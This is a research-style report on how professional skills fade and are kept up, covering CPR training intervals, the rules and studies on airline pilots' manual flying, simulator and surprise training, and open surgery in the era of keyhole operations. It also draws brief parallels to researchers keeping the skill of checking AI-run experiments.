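Lee (2026) reviewed 20 studies of CPR training in *Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education* and concluded that spaced training generally gave better retention than a single session. Many of the studies had design weaknesses, and Lee advises caution. Lee also cites Oermann's trial as evidence that spacing improves retention, but in that trial the groups with the shortest gaps between sessions scored highest, and nobody compared the groups after an equal time without practice.

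### When people can relearn a skill in time

If people relearn lost skills quickly, regular practice may be a waste of time. Earlier learning can still help decades later. *Two case studies of very long-term retention* (Maxcey, Shiffrin and colleagues, 2021) describes Richard Atkinson, a psychologist who relearned lists of words he had memorised for his dissertation 67 years earlier. He did not recognise the words, but he relearned them considerably better in their original order than in a scrambled one. Wijlens and colleagues cite earlier research on motor skills in which retraining rarely took more than half as long as the original training.

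Relearning on demand is a sound plan when people know in advance that they will need a skill and can still find a teacher or simulator. Tatel gives the example of army reservists, who may go for long periods without using their skills before being called up. A refresher just before deployment would require less training than years of monthly sessions, and the skill would be fresh. Astronauts on a long mission could rehearse a landing on the way. This approach does not help people who never learned the skill.

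Emergencies leave no time to relearn a skill. According to *Effects of deliberate practice at different training frequencies on long-term retention*, about 290,000 people a year have a cardiac arrest in US hospitals, and the nurse at the bedside is often the first to respond. An anaesthetist could regain the neck procedure with a few minutes of practice on a manikin, but a patient without oxygen can't wait that long. A pilot whose autopilot disconnects near the ground has no time to practise either, and even the five short runs that restored the Delft students' skill took seven and a half minutes.

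Verification skill is another exception, because people use it before they know that anything is wrong. An alignment researcher who can no longer spot a flawed result has no reason to relearn the skill.

The intervals in this research are only a loose guide for skills of that kind. Wijlens and colleagues limit their findings to basic hand control, and the CPR trials also tested a physical routine. To find a defensible interval for research skills, a laboratory could copy Anderson's design by assigning researchers to practise at different intervals and testing them all after a year on experiments with known faults.

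## Rules and advice on flying by hand, and whether they work

US rules require airline pilots to practise flying by hand in a simulator. On ordinary flights, the rules guarantee little hand flying beyond take-offs and landings, but regulators have advised airlines since 2013 to let their pilots do more.

### What the rules require

A US airline pilot must have made three take-offs and three landings in the aircraft type within the past 90 days. Pilots do most of their hand-flying during take-off and landing, so this requirement protects the part of the job that automation has changed least. According to Flight Safety Foundation, a pilot on short routes may make 12 or 15 take-offs and landings in a 20-hour trip, while a pilot on long routes typically makes two. A short-route pilot can therefore meet the requirement in one trip, while a long-route pilot needs at least two trips.

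Pilots must also complete recurrent training and pass recurrent checks. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lists the manoeuvres that airline training must include and that pilots must fly by hand. The list appears in the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), a guidance document of the kind called an advisory circular. The requirements themselves come from section 121.423 of the federal aviation regulations and from two appendices on training and checking. They include:

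- slow flight, and preventing and recovering from a stall
- recovery from an upset, in which the aircraft has pitched or rolled far outside its normal range
- flying without a reliable airspeed reading
- recovery from a bounced landing
- a take-off and an instrument approach, each with one engine failed
- a departure up to cruising height, and a descent, approach and landing.

Pilots do the most extreme exercises, such as full stalls and upsets, in a full flight simulator. The FAA had only recently added several of these manoeuvres when it wrote to airlines about hand-flying in 2017. One of the additions, flying without reliable airspeed, involves the fault that nearly all of Casner's pilots had trouble with.

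These rules specify the skills, the setting and the test, and airlines must follow them. But the FAA warns that many of the exercises are familiar and repetitive, so a pilot may do them well without having the broader skill. It suggests adding surprises, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without a flight director, automatic control of engine power or guidance from air traffic control.

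### What regulators recommend for ordinary flights

The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) was a safety alert that airlines were not required to follow. The agency had analysed data from normal flights, incidents and accidents and found an increase in manual handling errors. It asked airlines to give pilots chances to fly by hand when the workload was low, except in the high-altitude airspace where aircraft fly with reduced vertical separation, because crews there must use the autopilot.

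More detailed advice came from ACT ARC, a committee through which the US aviation industry advises the FAA on airline training. ACT ARC's *Recommendation 16-9* (2016) became the basis of a second alert, the FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), and the FAA repeated most of its content in the 2022 circular. An airline that followed this advice would do five things:

1. Encourage pilots to fly by hand, at least periodically, through the whole departure and the whole arrival, and potentially through an entire flight. ACT ARC specified that the first and last 1,000 feet were not enough.
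2. Let pilots practise with different combinations of automation.
3. Have crews first consider the weather and terrain, the time of day, their own fatigue and experience, the traffic, the condition of the aircraft and the demands of air traffic control.
4. Leave the decision to the captain, case by case.
5. Avoid blanket rules, such as never flying by hand at night, and avoid quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them.

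The table shows the five combinations of autopilot, flight director and autothrottle that the FAA gives as examples in its 2022 circular.

| Autopilot | Flight director | Autothrottle | What is left to the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | On | On | Steering, by following the flight director's cues |
| Off | On | Off | Steering by the cues, and setting engine power |
| Off | Off | On | Steering from the basic instruments |
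| Off | Off | Off | Steering from the basic instruments, and setting engine power |
| On | On | Off | Setting engine power |

None of the five combinations in the table involves switching off the flight management computer or its moving map. Casner's pilots did worst at navigating without them, and ACT ARC cited that study as showing that navigation and the recognition of failures fade quickly without practice. The FAA does say that raw-data flying may mean working without the map, but a pilot could use every combination in the table for years and never have to work out where the aircraft is.

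The circular also covers pilots who get less practice than others. Long flights carry extra pilots, who take turns at the controls, and the FAA wants airlines to make sure each of them regularly flies by hand. The FAA asks airlines to say how pilots should regain their skills after an absence.

Europe's regulator, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), is more cautious. It first issued a bulletin on the subject in April 2013 and revised it in June 2025. The revised version, *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), encourages hand-flying in training and, "when feasible", on ordinary flights. EASA refers airlines to the American circular, but where the FAA allows for extensive hand-flying in normal operations, EASA says airlines should first carefully assess the conditions under which pilots may practise with passengers aboard. Airlines should then write those conditions into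 their manuals and use recorded flight data to see whether hand-flying makes flights less precise. EASA can issue binding safety directives, but it judged that the problem did not warrant one.

The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body for air transport, covers flying by hand in its manual on preventing and recovering from upsets. ACT ARC took its list of what instructors need to know from that manual.

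The mandatory part of the system consists mainly of landings and simulator exercises, and has a required amount of practice, a test and a body that enforces them. The voluntary part covers hand-flying during the rest of an ordinary flight and has none of these. ACT ARC set no target because it knew of no evidence for any particular number of hours, and said the question should be reopened if evidence appeared. That was honest, but it leaves captains with no way to tell whether they have practised enough.

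### Do pilots who practise more fly better?

Three studies compare how well pilots flew by hand with how much they had practised. In one, which Flight Safety Foundation published in 2010, airline captain Michael Gillen tested 17 captains and 13 first officers who were in recurrent training. They flew five manoeuvres in a simulator without a briefing, autothrottle, flight director or computer map. A check pilot graded each manoeuvre from 1 to 5, where a 4 met the standard for an airline transport pilot certificate and a 3 meant small deviations that the pilot promptly corrected.

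| Manoeuvre | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Take-off | 3.20 |
| Missed approach | 3.07 |
| Engine failure during the take-off run | 3.03 |
| Instrument approach | 2.97 |
| Holding (circling in a set pattern while waiting to land) | 2.37 |

Pilots performed worst on the holding pattern, which they rarely if ever fly on raw data, and best on take-off, which they do often and partly by the basic instruments. This fits the idea that practice maintains skill, although the manoeuvres also differ in difficulty.

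In a questionnaire, all 30 pilots agreed, about half of them strongly, that they could fly a take-off with an engine failure, an instrument approach and a missed approach on raw data alone. Four out of five strongly agreed that they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet, and 79% agreed that they practised basic instrument skills often. If those answers are accurate, frequent hand-flying had not kept them up to standard. But the pilots weren't asked whether they left the flight director on. Practising with it on, as eleven of Casner's pilots did, would explain how someone could fly by hand every week and still struggle on raw data.

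Gillen also expected pilots of narrow-body aircraft, who make far more landings, to outperform pilots of wide-body aircraft, but he found no significant difference. With 18 pilots in one group and 12 in the other, he could have missed a moderate difference.

In his doctoral thesis at Cranfield University in England, *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) measured practice more directly. He recruited 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-fare airline. Each flew an instrument approach in a full simulator with one engine shut down, a crosswind, and no autopilot, flight director or autothrottle. Cloud hid the runway at the bottom of the approach, so the pilot had to climb away on the remaining engine.

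An examiner judged that 78% of the pilots flew to the standard the airline wanted. The other 22% were only tolerable, meaning that they did not necessarily endanger the aircraft but should not serve as an example to others. Nobody fell below the airline's minimum standard. A second examiner watched 16 of the flights and almost always agreed. All 66 pilots had just passed their compulsory annual licence check, so the check had missed a weakness that a half-hour exercise exposed.

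Ebbatson then asked how many approaches each pilot had recently flown with the autopilot off from about the start of the final descent. Pilots had flown an average of three in the past month, out of about 25 flights, and some had flown none. Those who had flown more of these approaches held a steadier airspeed in the simulator. The correlation between recent practice and variation in airspeed was −0.44 after allowing for total flying hours, so practice accounted for about a fifth of the differences between pilots in that variation. Total flying hours did not correlate with any measure of performance. Airspeed matters because poor speed control plays a part in many fatal accidents that investigators attribute to handling.

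He concluded that recent practice matters more than practice over a whole career, but his data support this less strongly than they appear to. He computed 74 measures of each pilot's flying, from airspeed to how much the pilot moved the rudder. Recent practice correlated significantly with 12 of them, and career hours in less automated aircraft with six. But the probabilities he reported show that he used a more lenient test for recent practice, one that looks for an effect only in the expected direction. On the stricter test he used for career hours, only five of the 12 remain significant, and chance alone would produce about four such results in 74 tests. All five are in the expected direction, and the link with airspeed is the strongest, so the finding is worth following up, but it is too fragile to base a rule on.

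The largest of the three studies also has the best sample. Haslbeck and Hoermann, in *Flying the Needles* (2016), randomly selected 126 airline pilots, which avoids the risk that only confident ones volunteer. They compared captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets on a raw-data instrument approach. Fleet was the strongest predictor of how far a pilot strayed from the correct path, ahead of time since flight school, total flying hours and hours on the aircraft type. Long-haul pilots did worse. Haslbeck and Hoermann recommend extra training for long-haul crews, or rosters that mix long and short routes.

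This contradicts Gillen, who found no difference between wide-body and narrow-body pilots. The larger study deserves more weight because it had four times as many pilots and measured their deviations from the flight path, while Gillen relied on a single grade out of five for each manoeuvre.

### What the studies leave open

The evidence makes it likely that pilots lose some precision when they seldom fly by hand, but it does not show that advising them to fly by hand restores that precision.

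A correlation between practice and skill could appear even if practice did nothing, because good pilots may choose to practise more. Most airlines let the crew decide when to fly by hand. Pilots who do it well will enjoy it and do it often, while those who are unsure will leave the autopilot on. Ebbatson acknowledges that a pilot's recent practice depends partly on the pilot's own attitude to risk, as well as on routes, seniority, absence and weather.

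Comparing fleets reduces that problem, since long-haul pilots cannot simply choose to make more landings. But they also fly different aircraft and work different hours than short-haul pilots, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The difference in practice between the fleets is mostly in the number of landings, while the FAA's advice concerns hand-flying through the climb and descent, which may help more or less than extra landings do.

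These three studies can't show whether the advice works. Gillen and Ebbatson each tested pilots before the FAA issued its first alert in 2013, and Haslbeck and Hoermann compared groups of pilots with one another. Judging the advice would require testing the same pilots before and after an airline changed its policy, which none of the studies did.

Accident data offer only a rough substitute. In 2013 the FAA reported an increase in handling errors. *Aircraft Handling and Manual Flying Skills* (2020), a report by the airlines' trade body, the International Air Transport Association, also found an increase in its own analysis of accidents. That is discouraging, but errors might have risen faster without the alerts, and the two organisations may have counted errors differently.

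A proper test would be simple to design. An airline could randomly assign half its crews to fly four raw-data approaches a month for a year while the rest kept to their normal habits. Examiners who did not know which crews were in which group would score everyone in the simulator at the start and end. The burden would be small, since Ebbatson's pilots were already flying close to four a month. Some pilots told IATA that they already fly at least one raw-data approach a month, so an easier but weaker test would compare airlines that expect this with similar airlines that do not. Either test would supply the evidence that ACT ARC lacked when it advised against quotas.

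### Why pilots still rarely fly by hand

The FAA's advice can only work if pilots follow it, and many do not or cannot. IATA's worldwide survey of pilots received 5,650 responses. Of the 3,778 pilots who answered a question about the importance of practice in manual flying, about 80% said they never thought it was becoming less important. Yet when IATA asked what share of their approaches they flew with autopilot, autothrottle and flight director all off, 1,650 of the 3,113 pilots who answered said none. Another 554 said either 5% or 10%, so at least seven in ten reported flying that way on no more than one approach in ten.

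IATA admits that several regions, including North America, supplied fewer pilots for the survey than it expected. People who care about hand-flying are also probably more likely to finish a 42-question survey on it, in which case the real figures would be worse than the reported ones.

Company policy is the most common obstacle. Overall, 36% of pilots said their airline supported hand-flying without limits. The share was 57% in Europe and 13% in the Middle East and North Africa. In a separate question, 69% said their airline allowed hand-flying within specific limits. Pilots described rules that allow hand-flying only below 10,000 feet, require the autothrottle to stay on, or forbid raw-data approaches. When IATA asked pilots to rank the causes of fading skills, about a third put policies that favour automation first, ahead of lack of practice and fatigue.

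Flight-data monitoring can discourage practice even where the manual allows it. To catch safety problems early, airlines check recordings from their aircraft for flights that went outside set limits of speed, height or descent rate. A pilot flying by hand holds speed and height less exactly than the computer does, and so is more likely to go outside those limits. Several pilots told IATA that their managers used the monitoring to punish people. One wrote that the manuals at his airline seemed to encourage hand-flying but "the safety culture discourages it". Another hesitated to disconnect the autopilot for fear of a warning letter. IATA recommends that airlines monitor hand-flying without punishing anyone.

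EASA's proposal that airlines use flight data to judge whether hand-flying makes flights less precise has the same problem. Flight data is the best available source for studying whether practice works, but if pilots expect the recordings to get them into trouble, those with the weakest skills will avoid practising, and the data will come mostly from confident pilots.

Pilots also avoid hand-flying for sensible reasons. It takes up attention, and the other pilot has to monitor the flight more closely while handling the radio and setting the instruments. In 4,264 answers about when they would leave the automation on, pilots mentioned bad weather 1,620 times, poor visibility 1,417 times, heavy traffic 700 times and fatigue 567 times. Busy airports also increasingly use arrival and departure routes designed for aircraft under computer control, which leave little room for practice.

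All of those reasons appear on the FAA's list of things to consider before flying by hand. A pilot based at a crowded airport who often finishes late and tired can therefore follow the advice and almost never practise. This is the drawback of avoiding quotas. The captain should judge whether to fly a particular approach by hand, but nobody is responsible for noticing when a pilot has not done so for six months.

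Airlines that restrict manual practice also have a real risk in mind. Ebbatson opens his thesis with an Airbus A321 crew who chose to fly an approach by hand in good weather and struck the runway with the tail. An airline bears the whole cost of such an accident, while the benefit of better-practised pilots is spread over years of uneventful flights.

A small survey suggests that little had changed by late 2025. Sunjoo Advani, who heads a training consultancy, questioned training managers and chief pilots at 23 airlines and presented the results with Kathy Abbott of the FAA. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), an article in the aviation-training press, reports that about 30% of respondents admitted knowing little about how well their pilots flew by hand. Only 17% trained hand-flying solely in simulators, and all the European airlines reported practice both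 in simulators and on ordinary flights. Like IATA, respondents cited fear of flight-data monitoring and airlines that discourage or prohibit practice.

Those answers came from managers, who have a reason to describe their own programmes well, and Advani doubted some of what they said. All the European respondents said they knew their pilots' proficiency, but he questioned whether monitoring by a safety department counts as knowing it. He planned a fully anonymous survey for 2026. He also wanted practice on ordinary flights to remain at least partly voluntary, while the airlines were divided on whether to make any of it compulsory.

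One comment in the survey raises the possibility of never-skilling, where pilots don't acquire the skill in the first place. Less experienced pilots practise hand-flying less than experienced ones do. Captains may be reluctant to let a new first officer switch the automation off, and the first officer may be reluctant to ask. The pilots who most need the practice are then the least likely to get it, and a policy that relies on first officers asking and captains agreeing will widen the gap in skill between junior and senior pilots.

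If a laboratory let its researchers run experiments without AI but judged them on how many experiments they finished, they would have the same reason to avoid practice that flight-data monitoring gives pilots. The laboratory could instead set aside certain hours for practice and exclude them from any measure of output. It could assign these hours first to junior staff, who are unlikely to ask for them.

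## Whether simulator and scripted drills carry over to real emergencies

Setting aside time for practice is worthwhile only if the skill carries over to real emergencies. Pilots practise emergencies in simulators, often knowing that a fault is coming. Trainers have a simple way to measure how well a simulator teaches ordinary flying, but it works poorly for emergencies, so researchers have had to test emergency training by surprising pilots.

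### The transfer effectiveness ratio

Flight trainers measure transfer, or how far practice in one setting helps in another, with the transfer effectiveness ratio:

ratio = (C − S) / H

Here C is the number of aircraft hours a control group needs to reach the required standard without simulator training. S is the number of aircraft hours a second group needs to reach the same standard after simulator training, and H is the number of hours that group spent in the simulator.

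Suppose pilots who train only in the aircraft need 20 hours to reach proficiency, and pilots who first spend 10 hours in a simulator need 14 hours in the aircraft. Each simulator hour then saves an average of (20 − 14) / 10 = 0.6 aircraft hours, or 36 minutes. The simulator saves money if an hour in it costs less than 60% as much as an hour in the aircraft.

The ratio usually falls as simulator time increases, because trainees learn the easiest lessons first. The first two rows of the table continue the example, and the third row shows a hypothetical case in which another 10 simulator hours save only two more hours in the aircraft.

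| Simulator hours | Aircraft hours still needed | Ratio for all simulator hours | Ratio for the last 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | – | – |
| 10 | 14 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 12 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

If an aircraft hour costs $400 and a simulator hour $100, the first 10 simulator hours cost $1,000 and save $2,400 in aircraft time. The next 10 cost $1,000 and save only $800. A school that looked only at the overall ratio, 0.4 aircraft hours saved per simulator hour, would think the second block worthwhile even though it loses $200.

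A ratio below zero means that the simulator taught something the trainee then had to unlearn, which trainers call negative transfer. Some aviation experts feared that a common way of teaching stall recovery could cause it. In a stall, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose. Instructors ask trainees to delay responding to the stall warning so that they can feel the stall develop, which might teach them to ignore the warning. *Negative transfer of training* describes an experiment in which 40 airline pilots practised for 30 minutes, either delaying their response or responding at once. The two groups showed no statistically significant difference in how well they flew when later surprised with a stall and a ground-proximity warning.

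The ratio has two weaknesses when the skill is handling an emergency. Airlines cannot stage real engine failures with passengers aboard, so nobody can count the hours that crews need in the air to become good at handling them. And if the proficiency test is the same exercise that trainees practised in the simulator, the ratio can be high even when the training prepares them for nothing else. Researchers have therefore had pilots practise an emergency and then face it in the simulator without warning or in an unfamiliar form.

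### Eighteen pilots who passed the familiar test

Casner and Geven ran such a test with another airline pilot, Kent Williams, before their study of hand-flying and navigation. *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013) reports on 18 working Boeing 747 pilots who faced a stall, an engine failure and wind shear, a sudden change in the wind that can reduce an aircraft's lift near the ground. The pilots met these emergencies both in the form airlines use for training and in forms they had not practised.

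All 18 pilots responded correctly to every emergency in its familiar form, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015). When the same emergencies came in an unfamiliar form, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors, and their responses became less alike. Haslbeck, Gontar and Schubert, in *How Can Procedures and Checklists Help Pilots in Abnormal Flight Situations?*, note that the pilots' actions, decisions and flying varied more than recurrent training would suggest.

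That spread matters to an airline as much as the errors do, because a drill that all 18 pilots pass doesn't show which of them would cope with something new. The weaker pilots in Ebbatson's study had also just passed their compulsory licence check.

Geven thought scripted drills left out recognition. The pilot knows which emergency is coming and when, and so never practises identifying it from its first signs. He argued that people must learn this skill. Other experiments fit his view. Haslbeck and colleagues describe a 2007 study by Nikolic and Sarter in which twelve Boeing 747 pilots faced three unexpected events, two involving confusion about what the automation was doing. All twelve struggled at some point, and nearly all failed to diagnose the situation properly. In Casner's later study, pilots whose recurrent training had covered puzzling instrument readings handled unfamiliar faults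 no better than the rest.

Scripted practice can also teach pilots to expect the wrong fault. Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World, Part 2* points out that pilots in a simulator quickly interpret the slightest abnormality during take-off as an engine failure. That guess is usually right in the simulator because instructors choose that fault so often. Real take-offs can go wrong in many other ways, and a pilot who has learned to assume an engine failure may begin that procedure when the problem is something else.

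### The same stall, announced and unannounced

Casner's experiment changed both the form of the emergency and the pilots' expectations, and his group did not report checking how surprised the pilots were. The errors could therefore have come from surprise, the unfamiliar form, or both. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) separated the two in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* by giving 20 airline pilots the same stall twice, once with warning and once without.

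The pilots averaged about 7,000 flying hours. They first had a briefing on the FAA's recommended steps for stall recovery. They then practised eight recoveries in a simulator at TNO, a Dutch research institute, and repeated the last until they could push the nose down quickly and firmly enough. For the announced test, the researchers told them a stall would come as they passed a landmark.

To make the stall a surprise, the researchers misled the pilots, saying that the second half of the session would be about illusions of movement. They asked the pilots to climb over a landmark and pay attention to how the climb felt. Just before the landmark, they asked each pilot to rate how sick he felt on a scale beside the throttles, so that he looked away from his instruments. Then they triggered the stall. Half the pilots had the surprise stall first, and half had the announced stall first.

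| Step in the recovery | Pilots who did it when they expected the stall | Pilots who did it when surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off the autothrottle first | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Began by lowering the nose | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Kept the nose down enough to avoid late or repeated stall warnings | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used the trim control to help lower the nose | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Fourteen pilots followed fewer of the steps when surprised, and none followed more. The average time to first respond rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds, though part of that delay must come from looking away.

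The pilots had practised the recovery in the same session, so skill decay cannot explain these results, and more frequent refreshers would not have solved their problem. Half of them had recovered from the same stall shortly before it surprised them, and the order of the two tests made no significant difference.

Landman and colleagues distinguish surprise, a mismatch between what a person expects and what is happening, from startle, the body's reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening. On a scale from 0 to 10, the pilots' ratings rose from 1.4 to 8.4 for surprise and from 1.2 to 4.3 for startle, while their anxiety hardly changed. The researchers attribute the errors mainly to surprise. People interpret what they see through a mental picture of the situation, and a pilot who thinks he is in a test of illusions has to replace that picture before he can find the right procedure.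 One pilot said that he had to switch from a different "mental image" of the task. When an instructor announces the stall, the pilot has made that switch before it begins.

All 20 pilots recovered without dramatic loss of height or excessive speed, so the lapses did not put anyone in danger. Many also missed steps when they knew what was coming, so they had not fully mastered the procedure. Landman and colleagues accept that full mastery might protect against surprise. Casner's study of 18 pilots is some evidence that it does not, because they performed the familiar drills without fault and still made mistakes when surprised.

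### Air France 447

Air France flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people aboard, all of whom died. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, France's civil aviation accident investigator, the captain left the cockpit at about 2:02 a.m. Greenwich time, and the two copilots flew on. At 2:10 the airspeed readings became wrong, probably because ice crystals had blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected and the flight controls changed to a different operating mode. The aircraft had stalled by the time the captain returned about a minute and a half later, and it remained stalled until it hit the sea, less than four and a half minutes after the readings failed.

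BEA describes a chain of errors that began with control movements that destabilised the flight path. The crew did not connect the loss of speed readings with the procedure for it. The pilot who was not flying noticed late that the aircraft was leaving its path, and the pilot at the controls did not correct it enough. The crew did not recognise that they were approaching a stall, then did not diagnose the stall itself, and so never took the actions that could have ended it.

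Most of those errors concern recognizing the problem. The crew had a procedure for unreliable airspeed, but they could use it only after working out that the readings were wrong. Casner's 16 pilots had similar trouble with false airspeed readings in the simulator.

Stall training at the time did little to prepare crews for this combination of events. An expert quoted by Flight Safety Foundation complained that recurrent training usually demonstrated stall recovery at 10,000 feet, whereas recent stall accidents had begun at cruising altitude or just before landing. The training also emphasised losing as little height as possible, which discourages pilots from lowering the nose far enough to recover. Regulators have since changed the required drills to address both problems.

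The accident is weaker evidence about training than people sometimes suggest. Flying's *The Final Chapter* tied almost all the events of the crash to crew training and expectations, but BEA's 41 safety recommendations also covered aircraft certification, cockpit design and relief of the captain. Nobody can know whether a different drill would have saved the flight.

Other crews with conventional training have handled unfamiliar emergencies well. In January 2009 a US Airways crew lost thrust in both engines after hitting birds and had about three minutes to land on the Hudson River, too little time to complete the checklists. In November 2010 an engine broke apart on a Qantas Airbus A380, and the crew, who had extra pilots on board to help and plenty of fuel, decided not to follow every procedure. Both crews knew early what had gone wrong with their engines, while the crew of flight 447 never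 understood what was wrong with their aircraft.

### Training with variety

Landman told PsyPost (2018) that skills from predictable, scripted training may be "brittle", meaning they may fail in an emergency. She added that researchers did not yet know how best to prepare pilots for surprise. Her group's next experiment, which Inside Science also reported, compared two ways of using a half hour of practice.

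Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated light aircraft with two propellers, which handled differently from their usual aircraft. This type is particularly dangerous when one engine fails, because the other pushes the aircraft round and rolls it over. Below about 80 knots the control surfaces are too weak to resist a working engine at full power, so the pilot must either keep the speed up or reduce power on the good engine.

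Both groups flew 14 practice runs with engine and rudder failures. The researchers told the first group what would fail, when, and how to respond, and these pilots flew nearly the same run several times before moving on to another failure. The researchers told the second group only that something would go wrong. After one attempt at each fault, they explained what had failed and how to respond, and the pilots tried a variation. For this group, the timing of the failure, the side it affected and the wind kept changing, and engine faults alternated with rudder faults.

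All the pilots then had to take off from a different airport with a short runway. The right engine gradually lost power, the left engine's power dipped briefly, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. None of them had practised landing in that condition. Nine of the ten pilots who had trained with variety landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten who had followed the script. In the scripted group, four pilots landed elsewhere and four lost control. Three of them had reacted to the aircraft's roll by adding power, which made the roll worse.

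Because there were so few pilots, the true benefit of varied practice could be anywhere from about 27 to 87 percentage points by a standard calculation. Three pilots in the varied group had already seen the danger because they began to lose control during practice, but the difference remained statistically significant without them.

Both groups also faced a surprise unrelated to their practice, in which the airspeed reading slowly drifted below the true speed. The varied group took 118 seconds on average to identify the fault and the scripted group took 136, a difference that chance could easily explain. The varied training apparently taught pilots how uneven engine power affects an aircraft, and they could apply that in a new situation. The training did not make them noticeably better at handling surprises in general. An airline that wants crews to cope with false instrument readings would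 therefore need to vary its instrument drills as well as its engine drills.

During practice, the varied group took longer to identify rudder failures throughout, and longer to identify engine failures until the second set of engine runs, when it had caught up. An instructor who watched only the practice would probably have judged the scripted course better. The researchers tested everyone immediately afterwards, so they did not measure the long-term effect.

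Pilots can also be trained to manage their reaction to surprise. In *Startle Effect Management* (2018), the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) and the airline KLM taught 40 pilots a short technique to use after an unexpected event. Pilots who used it gathered information more effectively, and a classroom lesson worked better when followed by coaching in the simulator. The course fitted into an ordinary recurrent training session, but NLR concluded that pilots would need more repetition for the effect to last.

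All 40 pilots were volunteers, so they may have performed better than typical pilots would. Haslbeck and colleagues describe an earlier study in which the volunteers turned out to be among the best performers once the airline also required randomly chosen pilots to take part.

### What makes a drill transfer

An announced drill leaves out most of what a real emergency demands. When an engine fails on a real flight, the pilot has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, choose a response and carry it out. When an instructor says that the left engine will fail at 200 feet, the pilot only has to carry out the response. Repeating the drill improves that last step, and the next check measures the same step again. Pilots can therefore do better on the check every year while learning little that would help with an unannounced fault.

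Drills prepare people better when trainees have to diagnose the problem and the faults vary enough that they cannot guess the answer. Landman's second experiment is the best evidence for this, but it changed several things at once, including how much the pilots knew, how much the runs varied and whether the faults alternated, so it cannot show which mattered most. Landman and colleagues also cite sports research in which varied practice helped people perform in new situations. Mathematics teachers apply the same principle when they mix different kinds of problem in one exercise, so that pupils have to choose a method.

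Without feedback, a trainee who gets a diagnosis wrong may not learn the right one. Pilots in the varied group learned the answer after their own attempt and could use it on the next run. Their results therefore support unannounced faults that an instructor explains afterwards, but do not show that unexplained surprises help.

Surprise is the hardest thing to build into a drill. Landman's team had to mislead their pilots about the purpose of the session, and an airline could not do that every six months. Pilots in a simulator also expect something to fail, which they usually do not on an ordinary flight. Variety is easier to provide, because an instructor can change which fault occurs and when without deceiving anyone.

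In some emergencies, pilots must also recognize that the standard procedure no longer fits. Haslbeck and colleagues designed a scenario for 60 crews in which a hydraulic failure leaves the landing gear stuck down, doubling fuel consumption. The crews must work through long checklists, choose a runway and then handle jammed wing flaps, and they land with about five minutes of fuel left. They could run out of fuel if they completed every checklist item in full, so they have to decide which items to skip.

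This judgement may become more important as automation improves. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022), in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, argue that aircraft now have too many possible states for designers to write a procedure for each one. They expect surprises to become rarer and more unusual as automation handles the common faults. This resembles Bainbridge's argument that operators need general strategies for unforeseen faults. But the pilots in Landman's second experiment improved only on the type of fault they had practised, so a course in general strategies would need its own test before an airline relied on it. Researchers are still collecting basic information about such events. *Unraveling the Unexpected* (2026), in *Human Factors*, set out to identify which events pilots find most unexpected and how they manage them.

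Scripted drills are still useful because pilots need to know a procedure before they can adapt it. Haslbeck and colleagues also acknowledge that standard scenarios let examiners judge everyone by the same criteria. An airline could keep the familiar drills for licence checks and run separate, ungraded sessions with unannounced faults. Grading these sessions would give crews a reason to find out the faults in advance.

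Evidence from other professions is thinner. The resuscitation trials described earlier measured how well staff performed a routine on a manikin, whereas a nurse on a hospital ward must first realise that the patient's heart has stopped. Boet's anaesthetists met the same simulated case each time. The aviation experiments have a related weakness, because they tested whether simulator training carried over to another simulator exercise. Only real emergencies could show whether the training carries over to them, and they are too rare and too varied for a fair test.

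Checking an experiment run by an AI agent consists almost entirely of noticing and diagnosing faults. If alignment researchers already knew that a drill's experiment contained a mistake, and roughly where, they would practice little of the skill the drill was meant to preserve.

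## Keeping open surgery skills as keyhole and robotic surgery take over

Surgeons who start an operation through small incisions sometimes have to finish it through a large one. They get little practice at this because the small-incision methods usually work. The best figures on the problem come from gallbladder removal, one of the most common operations in the world.

In open surgery, the surgeon makes a cut long enough to see the organs directly and reach them by hand. In keyhole (laparoscopic) surgery, the surgeon inflates the abdomen with gas, puts a camera and long thin instruments through several small incisions, and works from a screen. Robotic surgery uses similar incisions, but the surgeon sits at a console with a three-dimensional view and steers instruments that are held by robotic arms and have tips that bend like a wrist. The robot does not operate by itself, so it is not automation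 in the way an autopilot is, but it has much the same effect on the older technique, because surgeons stop using open surgery except when the newer technique fails.

Conversion is the switch from keyhole or robotic surgery to a large incision. Surgeons convert when they can no longer work safely through small incisions, for example because bleeding blocks the camera's view or because inflammation hides the bile duct, which they must not cut by mistake. Huy, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2025) point out in *The robotic era* that conversion protects the patient and is not in itself a complication.

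Conversion also changes which patients have open surgery. When every gallbladder operation was open, trainees could learn on the easy cases. Now the easy cases are keyhole operations from start to finish, and open surgery may happen only when the anatomy is confusing and the patient is already in trouble.

### What trainees still do by open surgery

Surgeons in training in the United States, called residents, log every operation they perform over five years. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), which accredits their training programmes, publishes the averages. The table shows figures from its *Surgery Case Logs National Data Report* (2019) for the 1,219 general surgery residents who finished that year.

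| Operation | Open, average per resident | Newer method, average per resident |
|---|---|---|
| Gallbladder removal | 8.4 | 121.6 (keyhole) |
| Appendix removal | 5.0 | 65.6 (keyhole) |
| Removal of part of the colon or rectum | 34.9 | 26.4 (keyhole) |
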